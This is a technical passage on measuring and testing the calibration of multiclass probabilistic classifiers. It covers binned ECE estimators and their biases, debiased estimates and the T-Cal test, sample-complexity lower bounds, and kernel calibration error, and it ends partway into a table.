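Even with two classes, any fixed set of bins can hide miscalibration. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show that for any bins on the interval, there is a case where the binned error is zero but the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49. In practice the underestimate is smaller. They recalibrated VGG16, an image classifier, and measured its top-class calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer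 bins. Cancellation within the wide bins explains such a rise, but noise could also contribute, since a plain binned estimate with 100 bins of 250 images each would be near 0.02 even for a calibrated model.

### Choosing the width

A rough calculation shows how the two biases trade off. Suppose the predictions fill the simplex fairly evenly, and the gap between r(p) and p changes at most in proportion to distance. In bins of width h, cancellation can then hide an error of order h. There are about 1/h^(K−1) bins with n·h^(K−1) examples in each, so noise adds an error of order 1/√(n·h^(K−1)). The two are equal when

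h = n^(−1/(K+1)).

For two classes this means n^(1/3) bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the same rate from bounds on the bias. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples allow a bin width of 0.05 for two classes, 0.1 for three and 0.43 for ten. Bins of width 0.43 separate little more than high probabilities from low ones. Halving both biases takes 8 times as many examples with two classes and 2,048 times as many with ten. These figures are for the plain binned estimate and are not lower bounds for all methods.

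The best width also depends on how quickly r varies, which is unknown. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives an example with forecasts of a continuous quantity, where the bins divide an interval. The error has an average size of 0.127 and alternates between positive and negative over 50 cycles. With 50 bins, each bin covers a full cycle, so the positive and negative errors cancel. With 303 bins, about 96 per cent of the error remains. That is also the most bins that 5,000 examples can support if the test's two error probabilities are to total at most 0.1. This maximum is proportional to n² times the fourth power of the error's average size, so halving the error would allow only a sixteenth as many bins.

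Practitioners mostly use a fixed number of bins, such as 10 or 15. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for 86 rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and the diagrams differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. Chatterjee and Barber compared several rules for choosing the number of bins on simulated two-class data. Ten bins missed much of the error when r oscillated, and n/20 bins overestimated it at every sample size. With √n or n^(1/3) bins, the estimates came close to the truth as n grew, but they needed much more data when r was complicated.

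### Letting the data place the bins

Real predictions are very unevenly spread, so bins of equal size leave some bins crowded and most empty. For two classes, the usual remedy is to give each bin the same number of examples. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that this generally reduces the bias compared with equal-width bins, although the best number of bins still changes with n. Dimitriadis and colleagues fit the best nondecreasing curve to the labels and treat each flat stretch as a bin, so the data determine both the number and the position of the bins.

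Both methods sort the predictions from lowest to highest, which is impossible for points on a simplex with three or more classes. Gupta and Ramdas suggest putting the n/B predictions with the highest probability for class 1 in the first bin, then the n/B remaining predictions with the highest probability for class 2 in the second, and so on, returning to class 1 after the last class. This fills every bin well, but the predictions in a bin may have little in common apart from one high coordinate. They also describe the method used above of repeatedly cutting off corners, which they call Sierpinski binning. With ten classes, the ten corners make up only 2 per cent of the simplex's volume, and the remaining 98 per cent is a single bin.

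They tried these schemes on the forest-cover data, with the seven classes merged into three and about 40,000 calibration examples. Each scheme improved the calibration of a logistic regression. They expect reasonable results only up to about five classes. *h-calibration* (2025) likewise concludes that all these schemes suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues split the predictions recursively. At each step they take a bin, find the class whose probability varies most within it, and cut at the mean of that probability. They stop when a bin holds no more than a set number of predictions, typically 1,000. Bins that large greatly reduce noise, but with ten classes they are wide in most directions, so more errors can cancel within each bin.

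### Testing with simulated labels

Since the noise depends on the classifier and the bins, an ECE means little unless we know what a calibrated classifier would have scored in the same situation. Consistency resampling, a method from weather forecasting, simulates such scores. It draws n predictions with replacement from the observed ones and, for each drawn prediction p, draws an artificial label with probabilities p, so the simulated data are calibrated by construction. It then computes the ECE with the same bins and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated ECEs at least as large as the real one.

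In 2019, Vaicenavicius and colleagues applied this method to LeNet, DenseNet and ResNet, the networks whose predictions for merged CIFAR-10 classes they plotted on the triangle. For the original ten classes, they computed half the L1 error and compared it with its average in simulations where the networks were calibrated.

| Network | Accuracy | Equal-size bins: measured | Equal-size bins: if calibrated | Recursive bins: measured | Recursive bins: if calibrated |
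|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.727 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| DenseNet | 0.933 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| ResNet | 0.934 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.007 |

With equal-size bins, nearly all of LeNet's 0.219 is noise, because a less accurate network spreads its predictions over more bins and the labels for those predictions vary more. This noise makes LeNet look almost four times as miscalibrated as the others. LeNet exceeds its simulated value by 0.004, about the size of the standard errors, while DenseNet and ResNet exceed theirs by 0.030 and 0.037. The recursive bins remove most of the noise and reverse the ranking, which agrees with the merged diagrams, where only LeNet looked calibrated.

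These differences underestimate the calibration error when there is a real gap, because noise then adds much less to an absolute distance than when there is none, and subtracting the simulated value removes too much. A large p-value from a test may only mean that the bins were too wide or held too few samples to reveal an error. A small p-value doesn't measure the size of the error, and as Lane points out, with enough data the test will reject every real classifier.

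### Subtracting the noise

For the squared error, noise can be removed directly, because it simply adds to the squared gap. Write e for the residual Y − f(X) of an example. The squared distance in a bin with m examples is the squared length of the average residual, and multiplying it out gives

(1/m²) · (Σ ‖eᵢ‖² + Σ eᵢ · eⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The first sum is positive even if the classifier is calibrated. The second averages to zero in that case, because the residuals are independent and each has mean zero. The debiased estimate of Lee and colleagues keeps only the second sum. A bin with a single example then contributes nothing, where before it contributed pure noise.

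Without debiasing, the estimate can rank classifiers in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues construct a two-class example in which the true frequencies are more extreme than the predictions. The labels then vary less than they would for a calibrated classifier, and for large n this lowers the plain estimate by more than the miscalibration raises it. The miscalibrated classifier therefore has the lower average estimate, an effect that disappears after debiasing.

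Debiasing also lowers the number of examples needed. With B equally filled bins, noise creates a bias of order B/n in the plain estimate. After the correction, each bin's remaining noise is as often negative as positive, so it partly cancels across bins and the total is of order √B/n. A squared error of ε² must exceed this noise to be detected. Kumar and colleagues prove the corresponding bounds for two-class models with B possible outputs, all of them reasonably common. Apart from constants and logarithms, the plain estimate is accurate to within half the true value with about B/ε² examples, and the debiased one with about √B/ε². For B = 100 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 40,000 and 4,000 examples.

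On the simplex, however, √B still grows exponentially with K if the bins are to stay narrow. Lee and colleagues derive the best number of bins for their test, which handles any number of classes. If r has a bounded slope, they divide each edge of the simplex into about n^(2/(K+3)) parts. With 10,000 examples, this gives 39 bins for two classes, 441 for three, 10,000 for five and 262,144 for ten. With ten classes, the bins far outnumber the examples, and if the predictions were evenly spread, the test would depend on about 190 pairs of examples that share a bin. Halving the smallest error that the test can detect then takes about 90 times as many examples, which is much better than a factor of 2,048 but still a large increase. The theory also assumes that predictions are spread over the whole simplex, but those of neural networks are concentrated near the corners.

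In their experiments on neural networks, Lee and colleagues reduced the problem to the top class, so K was 2. The results again show that a plain ECE is weak evidence about calibration. After recalibration with isotonic regression, the test rejected a ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.62 per cent on CIFAR-10 but did not reject a VGG-19 with 1.13 per cent.

In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) turn the debiased estimate into a confidence interval, which, unlike a test, gives a range for the size of the error. Their method applies to the k largest probabilities, from top-class calibration (k = 1) to full calibration (k = K), but its coverage guarantee holds only for small k. They also find that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which many calibration studies report, contain the true error too rarely, especially when that error is small.

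With two classes, one can do without bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort the examples by predicted probability, multiply the residuals of each pair of neighbours, and average the products. This works like a debiased estimate with two examples per bin, but with no bin width to choose. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error. But the method relies on sorting, so it doesn't extend to the simplex.

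### Fitting a curve before binning

Histogram binning also uses bins to recalibrate a classifier, and with B bins it needs about B/ε² examples to reach a calibration error of ε. Fitting a curve with a few parameters, such as a sigmoid, needs only about 1/ε² examples if some curve in the family is well calibrated. But the fitted curve's outputs are continuous, so errors within a bin can cancel and hide any remaining calibration error.

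Kumar and colleagues combine the two in a method they call scaling-binning. They split the calibration data into three parts. They fit the curve on the first, use the second to choose B bins that each contain the same number of fitted values, and use the third to compute the average fitted value in each bin, which the recalibrated classifier returns. This average is much less noisy than the average of labels used in histogram binning, because the fitted values within a bin are close together, while labels are all 0 or 1. The method therefore needs only about B + 1/ε² examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For B = 100 and ε = 0.02, this is 2,600, compared with 250,000 for histogram binning. Because the recalibrated classifier has only B possible outputs, the debiased estimate can measure its error without any cancellation.

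The guarantee is that the squared error is at most twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε². If no curve in the family fits well, more data won't help. In an experiment with 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35 per cent lower classwise error than histogram binning. The theory covers two classes, and the experiments treat either the top class or each class separately, so a classifier recalibrated this way could still have the errors that class-by-class checks miss. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether full calibration can be achieved efficiently.

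## How many samples testing and estimation require

Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with any method, even distinguishing a perfectly calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with K. Within that limit, a better method might still need fewer examples than the estimates in the previous section, which all relied on bins.

### The repeated-prediction argument

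The proof compares two populations. In both, f returns vectors from a finite set V, each equally often, and no two vectors in V are close together.

- In the fresh-label population, every example has its own random label, which is class k with probability pₖ. The classifier is perfectly calibrated.
- In the fixed-label population, each vector in V has one label, which chance picks once with the same probabilities. All examples with that prediction share the label, so r(p) is a corner of the simplex. If every input with the prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) belongs to class 2, for instance, the L1 gap there is 1.4.

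Gopalan and colleagues keep every vector in V at an L1 distance of at least 1/3 from each corner. The L1 calibration error of the fixed-label population is therefore at least 1/3.

As long as all the predictions in a sample differ, the two populations produce samples with the same distribution, because in both cases each label is a single random draw from its prediction. Only a repeated prediction can distinguish the populations, because two different labels for the same prediction show that the labels aren't fixed. By the birthday problem, if V has N members, the first repeat comes after about 1.25√N examples on average, which is about 1,300 for N = 2²⁰ (roughly a million predictions).

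The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the number of examples any test needs. The chance of a repeat among n examples is at most n²/(2N), and the test's acceptance rates in the two populations can't differ by more than that. If a test is right at least two thirds of the time in both populations, those rates differ by at least 1/3, so it needs at least 0.8√N examples, or about 840 here.

We can build a large V by adding vectors until every remaining point of the simplex is either within an L1 distance ε of a chosen vector or too near a corner. The balls of radius ε around the chosen vectors then cover nearly the whole simplex, and each takes up at most a fraction (2ε)^(K−1) of its volume. For ε = 1/4 and at least eight classes, V must therefore have at least 2^(K−2) members. With 22 classes, V can contain a million predictions. With 100 classes, it can contain 2⁹⁸, and a test needs at least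 4.6 × 10¹⁴ examples.

### More forgiving measures of error

For the L1 error, the argument works even with two classes. Any number of different predictions fit between 1/6 and 5/6 on the two-class interval, and the L1 error of the fixed-label population stays at 1/3 or more, so no sample size is enough for every case. Lee and colleagues prove that this remains true even if r must be continuous. For an error of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of α, every test has a worst-case miss rate of at least 1 − α, however large n is, so no test does better in the worst case than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

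The fixed-label population resembles an ordinary test set. In a finite collection of images where no two get exactly the same prediction vector, r(p) is the label of a single image, and the L1 error is the average distance between predictions and labels. Few people would call a classifier miscalibrated because of that distance.

Gopalan and colleagues therefore state their theorems for two measures that penalize such errors only slightly. The distance to calibration is the average L1 distance the predictions would have to move to make f perfectly calibrated. Suppose f gives class 1 a probability of 0.49 or 0.51, equally often, and class 1 always occurs in one case and never in the other. The L1 error is about 1, but moving both predictions to 0.5 makes f calibrated, so the distance to calibration is at most 0.02. The full smooth calibration error instead uses test functions in which each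 weight lies between −1 and 1 and changes between two predictions by no more than the L1 distance between them. This error is at most four times the distance to calibration.

With two classes, this makes testing easy. According to *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024), about 1/ε² examples are enough to detect a distance to calibration of ε. With K classes it doesn't help nearly as much. Any test that separates an error of zero from an error of at least α, under either measure, needs

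n ≥ (c/α)^((K−1)/2)

examples once K is large enough, where c is a constant.

Smoothness keeps a test function from fitting noise only where predictions have close neighbours, and in V every two predictions are at least ε apart. In the fixed-label population, a test function can return each prediction's one-hot label. Its average product with the residual is the average of one minus the probability that f gave to the label, which is at least 1/6. The function changes by at most 2 over a distance of at least ε, so multiplying it by ε/2 makes it smooth enough and leaves an average product of at least ε/12. With ε = 1/4, the error is at least 0.02. Only six such predictions fit on the two-class interval, so a sample of a few dozen would contain many repeats.

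The theorem describes how the required number of examples grows with K, but its explicit constants give weak bounds when K is small. With ten classes and ε = 1/4, the volume argument guarantees only 256 predictions, which rules out only tests that use 13 examples or fewer. Lowering ε to 0.02 raises the requirement to 1.1 million examples, but the smooth calibration error might then be as small as 0.0017. V could be larger than the volume argument guarantees, so testing with ten classes may well require more examples than these bounds show. But the theorem alone doesn't explain the trouble people have with CIFAR-10.

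*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), which deals with calibration inside many subgroups, found that the known sample sizes for the smooth and full versions grow exponentially with the number of labels, while versions that use low-degree polynomials as test functions need only polynomially many samples. Gopalan and colleagues show that the exponential growth is not a defect of the known algorithms. They avoid it by restricting each test function to a single weighted sum of the probabilities.

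### Assuming that r is smooth

Another option is to make an assumption about r itself. Statisticians usually assume that the gap r(p) − p has Hölder smoothness of some degree s. For s = 1, the gap changes at most in proportion to the distance between predictions. For s = 1/2, it may change as fast as the square root of the distance, which allows very steep stretches. For s = 2, the slope of the gap also changes at most in proportion to the distance.

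The earlier calculation for bins of width h assumed s = 1. For any s up to 1, cancellation can hide an error of order hˢ instead of h, and balancing this against the noise gives the standard rate for regression on K−1 dimensions: the error in estimating r shrinks like

n^(−s/(2s+K−1)).

For s above 1 the rate is the same, but achieving it requires fitting a sloping or curved surface in each neighbourhood instead of taking an average. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the average of the k nearest labels. At this rate, estimating r to within ε takes about ε^−(2+(K−1)/s) examples.

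Detection is cheaper. With B bins, the debiased estimate needs about √B/ε² examples to detect an error of ε. To keep an error of that size from cancelling, the bins must have a width of about ε^(1/s), so B is about ε^−((K−1)/s), and n is about ε^−(2+(K−1)/(2s)). Turned around, the smallest error that n examples can reveal is of order

n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)).

T-Cal, the test by Lee and colleagues, achieves this rate, and they prove that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The table gives the resulting sample sizes for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants.

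| Classes K | Estimating r, s = 1 | Detecting miscalibration, s = 1 | Detecting miscalibration, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 320 | 180 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 5 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10¹¹ | 3.2 million | 18,000 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰¹ | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

For s = 1, each additional class multiplies the sample size by 10 for estimation and by about 3.2 for detection. Smoothness matters as much as the task, since estimating r when s = 2 takes as many examples as detecting an error when s = 1. The ignored constants can depend on K, so these figures are better for comparing tasks than for planning a study.

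The repeated-prediction argument also explains why testing requires fewer samples than estimation. Starting from a calibrated classifier, we can divide the simplex into B small cells and shift r slightly in each cell, in one of two equally likely directions. Because the directions are equally likely, a single example in a cell carries no information about whether there is a shift. Two examples in the same cell carry some, since a shift makes their residuals agree slightly more often. Detection therefore needs enough pairs that share a cell, and √B examples already produce some, whereas estimation needs many examples in nearly every cell. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, give this proof for the related problem of testing whether two samples come from the same distribution, where the rate in d dimensions is n^(−2s/(4s+d)).

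They also explain why decades of work on that problem hardly mentioned the curse of dimensionality. Earlier papers often proved that a test could detect differences of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions, but those results assume that the difference keeps the same shape as it shrinks with growing n. In the worst case the shape changes too, and the test has to look for finer patterns as n grows.

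Measuring the size of the error is a third task, between detecting an error and estimating r. For the squared error, it takes about as many samples as detection, because the noise in the debiased estimate is of order √B/n for both tasks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for two-class predictors with m possible outputs. Estimating a strict version of the calibration error across subgroups to within ε takes more than √(md)/(90ε²) examples, where d grows with the richness of the collection of subgroups. The bound holds even if the input distribution is known and computing power is unlimited. Lee and colleagues know of no way to debias the binned estimate of the L1 error, so the same saving in samples is not yet available for that error.

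### T-Cal

T-Cal rejects calibration if the debiased estimate, computed with m^(K−1) bins, exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues derive a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below α for any r, smooth or not. This threshold is conservative, so in practice they recommend setting it by consistency resampling instead. T-Cal is guaranteed to detect a sufficiently large error only if the gap r(p) − p is smooth and the density of predictions stays between two positive constants over the whole simplex.

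The best m depends on s, which is unknown in practice. The adaptive version therefore runs the test with m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, gives each run an equal share of α, and rejects if any run does. Using several values of m lets it detect both broad errors, which show up in coarse bins, and rapid oscillations, which need fine ones. Adapting increases the detectable error by a factor of only (log n)^(s/(4s+K−1)), which is about 1.6 for two classes, s = 1 and n = 10,000. For that n, the adaptive test uses about two dozen values of m with two classes but only three with ten classes. With 100 classes it uses only m = 2, which already gives 2⁹⁹ bins.

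In simulations, Lee and colleagues spread the predictions evenly over the two-class interval and let r oscillate around the diagonal. They compared T-Cal with an ECE in a fixed number of bins and with a test that goes back to Cox in 1958, which fits a logistic curve to the labels and checks its slope and intercept. With 10,000 examples and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, T-Cal missed far fewer of the miscalibrated cases than either of the other tests. More data do not help those tests much, because the oscillations cancel within a fixed bin and along a fitted curve. T-Cal's bins become narrower as n grows, and the smallest error it could detect fell with n at the predicted rate. But the simulation favours T-Cal, because the test was given the true smoothness and the oscillations were of the kind it is designed to find.

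The experiments on real classifiers cover nine neural networks, three each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. T-Cal rejected the hypothesis of calibration for all nine. Lee and colleagues then recalibrated each network separately with a sigmoid, a polynomial and isotonic regression, and T-Cal rejected the hypothesis for 16 of the 27 recalibrated versions.

These tests covered only the top class, but the formula suggests what a test of full calibration could have detected with the same sample sizes. With s = 1 and the 8,000 test images that remained after recalibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the smallest detectable error is about 0.03 for the top class, 0.25 for all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.84 for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, again ignoring constants. Two probability vectors can be at most 1.41 apart in L2 distance, so a test with 100 classes could detect only very large errors.

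It is hard to check whether the gap is smooth for real networks. Lee and colleagues sketch an argument that it could be if the network is differentiable, each image determines its label, and the boundaries between classes in image space are not too rough, though they call this last condition essentially unverifiable. They expect smoothness may fail badly for decision trees and random forests on discrete features.

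### Where real predictions lie

The worst cases behind these bounds have predictions spread all over the simplex, whereas those of accurate neural networks are concentrated near its corners. The region where one of ten classes has a probability above 0.9 makes up one hundred-millionth of the simplex's volume, but it contains the 92 per cent of ResNet-50's CIFAR-10 predictions mentioned earlier. T-Cal's assumption about the density can therefore hold only with constants so extreme that its guarantee of detection is of little use. The construction of Gopalan and colleagues also differs greatly from this case, because it avoids the corners and so excludes every prediction with a probability above 5/6.

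*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that the vast majority of the probabilities that networks return are tiny, but many second and third choices still have a substantial probability. The predictions of less accurate classifiers are less concentrated, which is why Vaicenavicius and colleagues found much more noise in LeNet's ECE than in ResNet's.

Language models are classifiers with a class for every possible next token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the effective number of likely next tokens at each step as the exponential of the average entropy, and calls this the branching factor. It finds that base models start with diverse outputs and that alignment tuning sharply concentrates the probability at early positions.

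Small probabilities do not make a set of predictions low-dimensional in the strict sense. *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* (2017) estimated the dimension of a network's activations around nine ImageNet images. The two layers before the output have 4,096 units each, but their activations had a much lower dimension. The output layer, which has one score per class, had a dimension of exactly 1,000, the largest possible. Turning the scores into probabilities removes only one dimension. But the number of dimensions does not measure how far the predictions vary in each direction, and a set can extend in 999 directions while being extremely thin in most of them. A direction in which the probabilities vary by 0.001 hardly matters for a test with bins of width 0.1.

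### What concentration can rescue

If predictions did lie on a d-dimensional surface, d would replace K−1 in the rates. For estimation, this requires no special method. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) shows that the error of a nearest-neighbour average depends only on the dimension of the data near the query point, because the nearest neighbours are as close as they would be in a space of that dimension.

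Lee and colleagues show how to detect miscalibration with a two-sample test. Half of the examples keep their real labels, and in the other half a random draw from the prediction replaces each label. If f is calibrated, the predictions that come with label k have the same distribution in both halves, so any two-sample test can serve as a calibration test. This achieves the same rate as T-Cal, but splitting the data makes it less powerful in practice. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that if both samples in a two-sample problem lie on the same surface, the rate depends on the dimension of that surface instead of the dimension of the whole space. The two halves meet this condition because their predictions come from the same classifier. A test that tries several bin widths adapts to an unknown surface and needs only slightly more examples. For ten classes, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, going from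 nine dimensions to two would lower the number of examples from 3.2 million to 1,000.

Real predictions are unlikely to lie on one such surface. If each ImageNet prediction puts nearly all its probability on three classes, it lies close to a two-dimensional triangle, but the triangle varies between images, and 1,000 classes form about 166 million triangles. If all were equally common, detecting an error of 0.1 would take around 13 million examples instead of 1,000, and estimating r would take 1.7 trillion instead of 10,000. Some are surely more common than others, because similar classes, such as related breeds of dog, tend to receive probability on the same images. The resulting reduction in sample size depends on how few combinations account for most predictions, which none of these works measures for full calibration.

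Concentration also helps least with the predictions whose exact probabilities are most likely to affect a decision. In the CIFAR-10 example, these are the 8 per cent of images, about 800, with no probability above 0.9. An L1 error of 1/3 on all of them would add only 0.027 to the overall error. Within this group, with 800 examples spread over nine dimensions, the formula for s = 1 gives a smallest detectable error of about 0.36.

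The smoothness assumption is doubtful near the corners, where most predictions lie. For example, if an overconfident two-class classifier's log odds are always twice as large as they should be, the true frequency is 0.0099 when it predicts a probability of 0.0001. Close to zero, r(p) is nearly the square root of p, so its slope has no upper limit and s is only 1/2, even though the miscalibration follows a simple formula with one parameter. For s = 1/2, detecting an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 examples with two classes and 10¹¹ with ten. The true log odds are a linear function of the predicted log odds here, so a method that bins or averages log odds instead of probabilities would need far fewer examples.

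## Kernel tests of calibration

With bins, two predictions either belong together or have nothing to do with each other, even if they lie just either side of a boundary. A kernel replaces this rule with a degree of similarity. It is a function k(p, q) that, in the cases used here, equals 1 when the predictions p and q coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One common choice is the Laplace kernel,

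k(p, q) = exp(−d(p, q)/ν),

where ν is the width and d is here half the L1 distance, so it runs from 0 to 1. Take ν = 0.5. The predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are 0.1 apart and have a similarity of 0.82. Between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) the distance is 0.7 and the similarity 0.25.

### From test functions to pairs of examples

Widmann and colleagues use the kernel k to define the class W of test functions. Each function in W is a sum of bumps, or a limit of such sums. A bump centered at prediction qᵢ has the form k(p, qᵢ)uᵢ, where uᵢ is a vector of K weights, so a sum of bumps is w(p) = Σ k(p, qᵢ)uᵢ. The squared size of w is the sum of k(qᵢ, qⱼ)(uᵢ · uⱼ) over all pairs of bumps, and W contains the functions of size at most 1. The kernel calibration error (KCE) is the largest average product between the residual and a function in W.

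Finding the best test function takes no search. Suppose a sample has predictions pᵢ and residuals eᵢ, and put a bump at every prediction with its own residual as the weights:

m(p) = (1/n) Σ k(p, pᵢ)eᵢ.

The average product of any w with the residuals equals the inner product of w and m in the space of these functions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that is largest when w points in the same direction as m, and the maximum is the size of m. The same argument for the whole population gives

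KCE² = E[ k(f(X), f(X′)) (e · e′) ],

where e and e′ are the residuals of two independent examples. Neither r nor a supremum is left in the formula.

If the examples for the two similar predictions above both have label 1, the residuals are (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) and (0.5, −0.4, −0.1), and their dot product is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.33. If the second label is 2 instead, the second residual is (−0.5, 0.6, −0.1) and the dot product is −0.37. If the second label is 3, the dot product is −0.17. Multiplying these by the similarity of 0.82 gives 0.27, −0.30 and −0.14.

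If f is calibrated, the second label is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the three products average to zero. The same is true for every pair, because the kernel depends only on the predictions and the second residual averages to zero whatever the first is. If f is miscalibrated, the average for a pair is k(p, q) times the product of the two gaps, (r(p) − p) · (r(q) − q). This is positive when nearby predictions err in the same direction.

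The Laplace kernel and the Gaussian kernel, which uses the squared distance, are universal, meaning that weighted sums of kernel functions centered at different points can approximate any continuous function. Widmann and colleagues prove that with a universal kernel the KCE is zero only if f is fully calibrated.

### Three estimators, and an earlier measure for the top class

The simplest estimate averages over all n² ordered pairs, including each example paired with itself. As in the plain binned estimate, those self-pairs make the result too high on average, and leaving them out gives an unbiased estimate:

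U = 2/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(pᵢ, pⱼ)(eᵢ · eⱼ), summed over i < j.

The debiased binned estimate has much the same form but counts only pairs in the same bin. Since U uses every pair, the computation it requires grows with n². Another unbiased estimate, L, requires less computation. It pairs the first example with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and averages those n/2 products.

L takes less computation than U but needs far more data. For a calibrated classifier, the variance of L is n − 1 times that of U. With 250 examples, the standard deviation of L is about 16 times as large, and L would need about 62,000 examples to match the precision of U. Widmann and colleagues computed U for 1,000 examples and 1,000 classes in around 0.1 seconds, so there is little reason to use L for calibration sets of that size.

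In 2018, Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), a kernel measure for the top class. Let s be the largest probability and c equal 1 if the predicted class is right and 0 otherwise. The squared MMCE is the average of k(s, s′)(c − s)(c′ − s′) over pairs, where k is the kernel. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes it as ECE with a kernel in place of hard bins. Widmann and colleagues show that it is the KCE of a two-class problem, "right" against "wrong", so it misses the same kinds of miscalibration as any other top-class check. The MMCE is exactly zero for the three-class classifier that returns the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

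The estimate was intended mainly for training neural networks. It changes smoothly with the predictions, except when the top class switches, so it can be added to the loss. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) adapts it to train a classifier that may decline to answer, so that the predictions it does make are calibrated.

### Tests and simulations

Widmann and colleagues give two ways of turning an estimate into a test. The first is a bound that holds for any classifier and any distribution of inputs. For a kernel with a maximum of 1, it rejects calibration at the 5 per cent level when U or L exceeds

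2 · √(2 ln 20) / √(n/2),

which is 0.44 for n = 250. The second relies on n being large. L is then approximately normal, so its standard error is enough. The limit of U is a weighted sum of infinitely many squared normal variables with unknown weights, and they approximate it by bootstrapping, that is, by recomputing a version of the statistic on resampled data.

They compared these tests in simulations with K = 10 and n = 250, drawing 10,000 datasets from each of three populations. The predictions came from a distribution that puts most of them near the edges of the simplex, as trained networks do. In the first population, the labels were drawn from the predicted probabilities, so the classifier was calibrated. In the second, half the labels were drawn this way and the rest were always class 1. In the third, the labels were uniformly random and independent of the predictions. Half the L1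 error is 0, 0.45 and 0.71 respectively.

On the calibrated population, the large-sample tests had false-alarm rates close to the chosen level. The binned test, which used ten equal intervals per class and consistency resampling, rejected too often, and its p-values became less reliable as the number of classes grew. A likely reason is that resampling with replacement repeats some predictions. Only about 158 of 250 predictions appear in a typical resample, so the bins are fuller than in the real data and the simulated ECE is too low. The same problem may affect the simulated values for LeNet, DenseNet and ResNet in the section on bins, at least for the equal-size bins, where most of the ECE was noise.

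On the two miscalibrated populations, the large-sample test based on U was very powerful. Tests that used the distribution-free threshold of 0.44 had little power, because the true KCE² was only around 0.1 in the second population and 0.02 in the third. L did worse than U. In the third population its estimates ranged from roughly −0.05 to 0.1, often too wide a spread to reveal the true value of 0.02.

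These results are encouraging for 250 examples and ten classes, but the calibration errors in these tests were very large. The recursive bins gave an estimate of about 0.04 for half the L1 error of DenseNet and ResNet, a tenth of the smaller error in these tests.

### Dimension-free convergence and the lower bound

The accuracy of the estimate does not depend on the number of classes, K. The function m is an average of n independent terms, each of size at most √2, so it comes within about √(2/n) of its expectation in a space of any dimension. Widmann and colleagues derive an explicit guarantee from this. With n = 10,000, the plain estimate of the KCE is within 0.063 of the true value with 95 per cent probability.

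This is consistent with the theorem that even detecting large errors takes exponentially many examples, as the fixed-label population from the theorem's proof shows. In that population, each of N equally common predictions keeps a single randomly drawn label. Two examples with different predictions have unrelated labels, so their contribution to KCE² averages to zero over the random choice of labels. Only pairs with the same prediction contribute on average, and they make up 1/N of all pairs, so the average KCE² is below 1/N.

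With 22 classes and N of about a million, the KCE is typically below 0.001, although the L1 error is at least 1/3. The estimate from 10,000 examples has the promised accuracy, but that is not enough to distinguish this classifier from a calibrated one.

The full smooth calibration error, by contrast, stays at 0.02 or more, because its test functions are limited only in height and slope. A kernel function's size is also limited, and every additional bump adds to it, so a function that follows a million unrelated labels can have only tiny bumps.

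Changing the kernel's width does not avoid the theorem's lower bound either. If the kernel is so narrow that only identical predictions count, the number of examples needed for U grows like √N, the same rate as the bound. A wide kernel adds noise from unrelated pairs, and the number grows like N.

For two classes, the relation to other measures is closer, but it depends on the kernel. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that the error under the Laplace kernel tracks the distance to calibration up to polynomial factors. The error under the Gaussian kernel does not. Some distributions have a smooth calibration error of the order of a power of ε but a Gaussian kernel error only of order exp(−1/ε). This happens because Gaussian bumps are so smooth that a weighted sum of them needs very large weights to match a rapid oscillation. With many classes, the lower bound of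 Gopalan and colleagues applies to any kernel error that tracks the distance to calibration in this sense.

### The width decides which errors count

Equally large errors can have very different kernel values, even without an exponential number of predictions. The next table again uses the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In the original classifier, the gap is either (0.1, −0.1, 0) or its negative, and swapping any two entries of the prediction flips its sign. In the comparison classifier, the gap is (0.1, −0.1, 0) at all six predictions. Both classifiers have an L1 error of 0.2 and a squared error of 0.02. The last column gives the n at which KCE² is twice the standard deviation that U would have under calibration.

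| Direction of the gap | Width ν | KCE² | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
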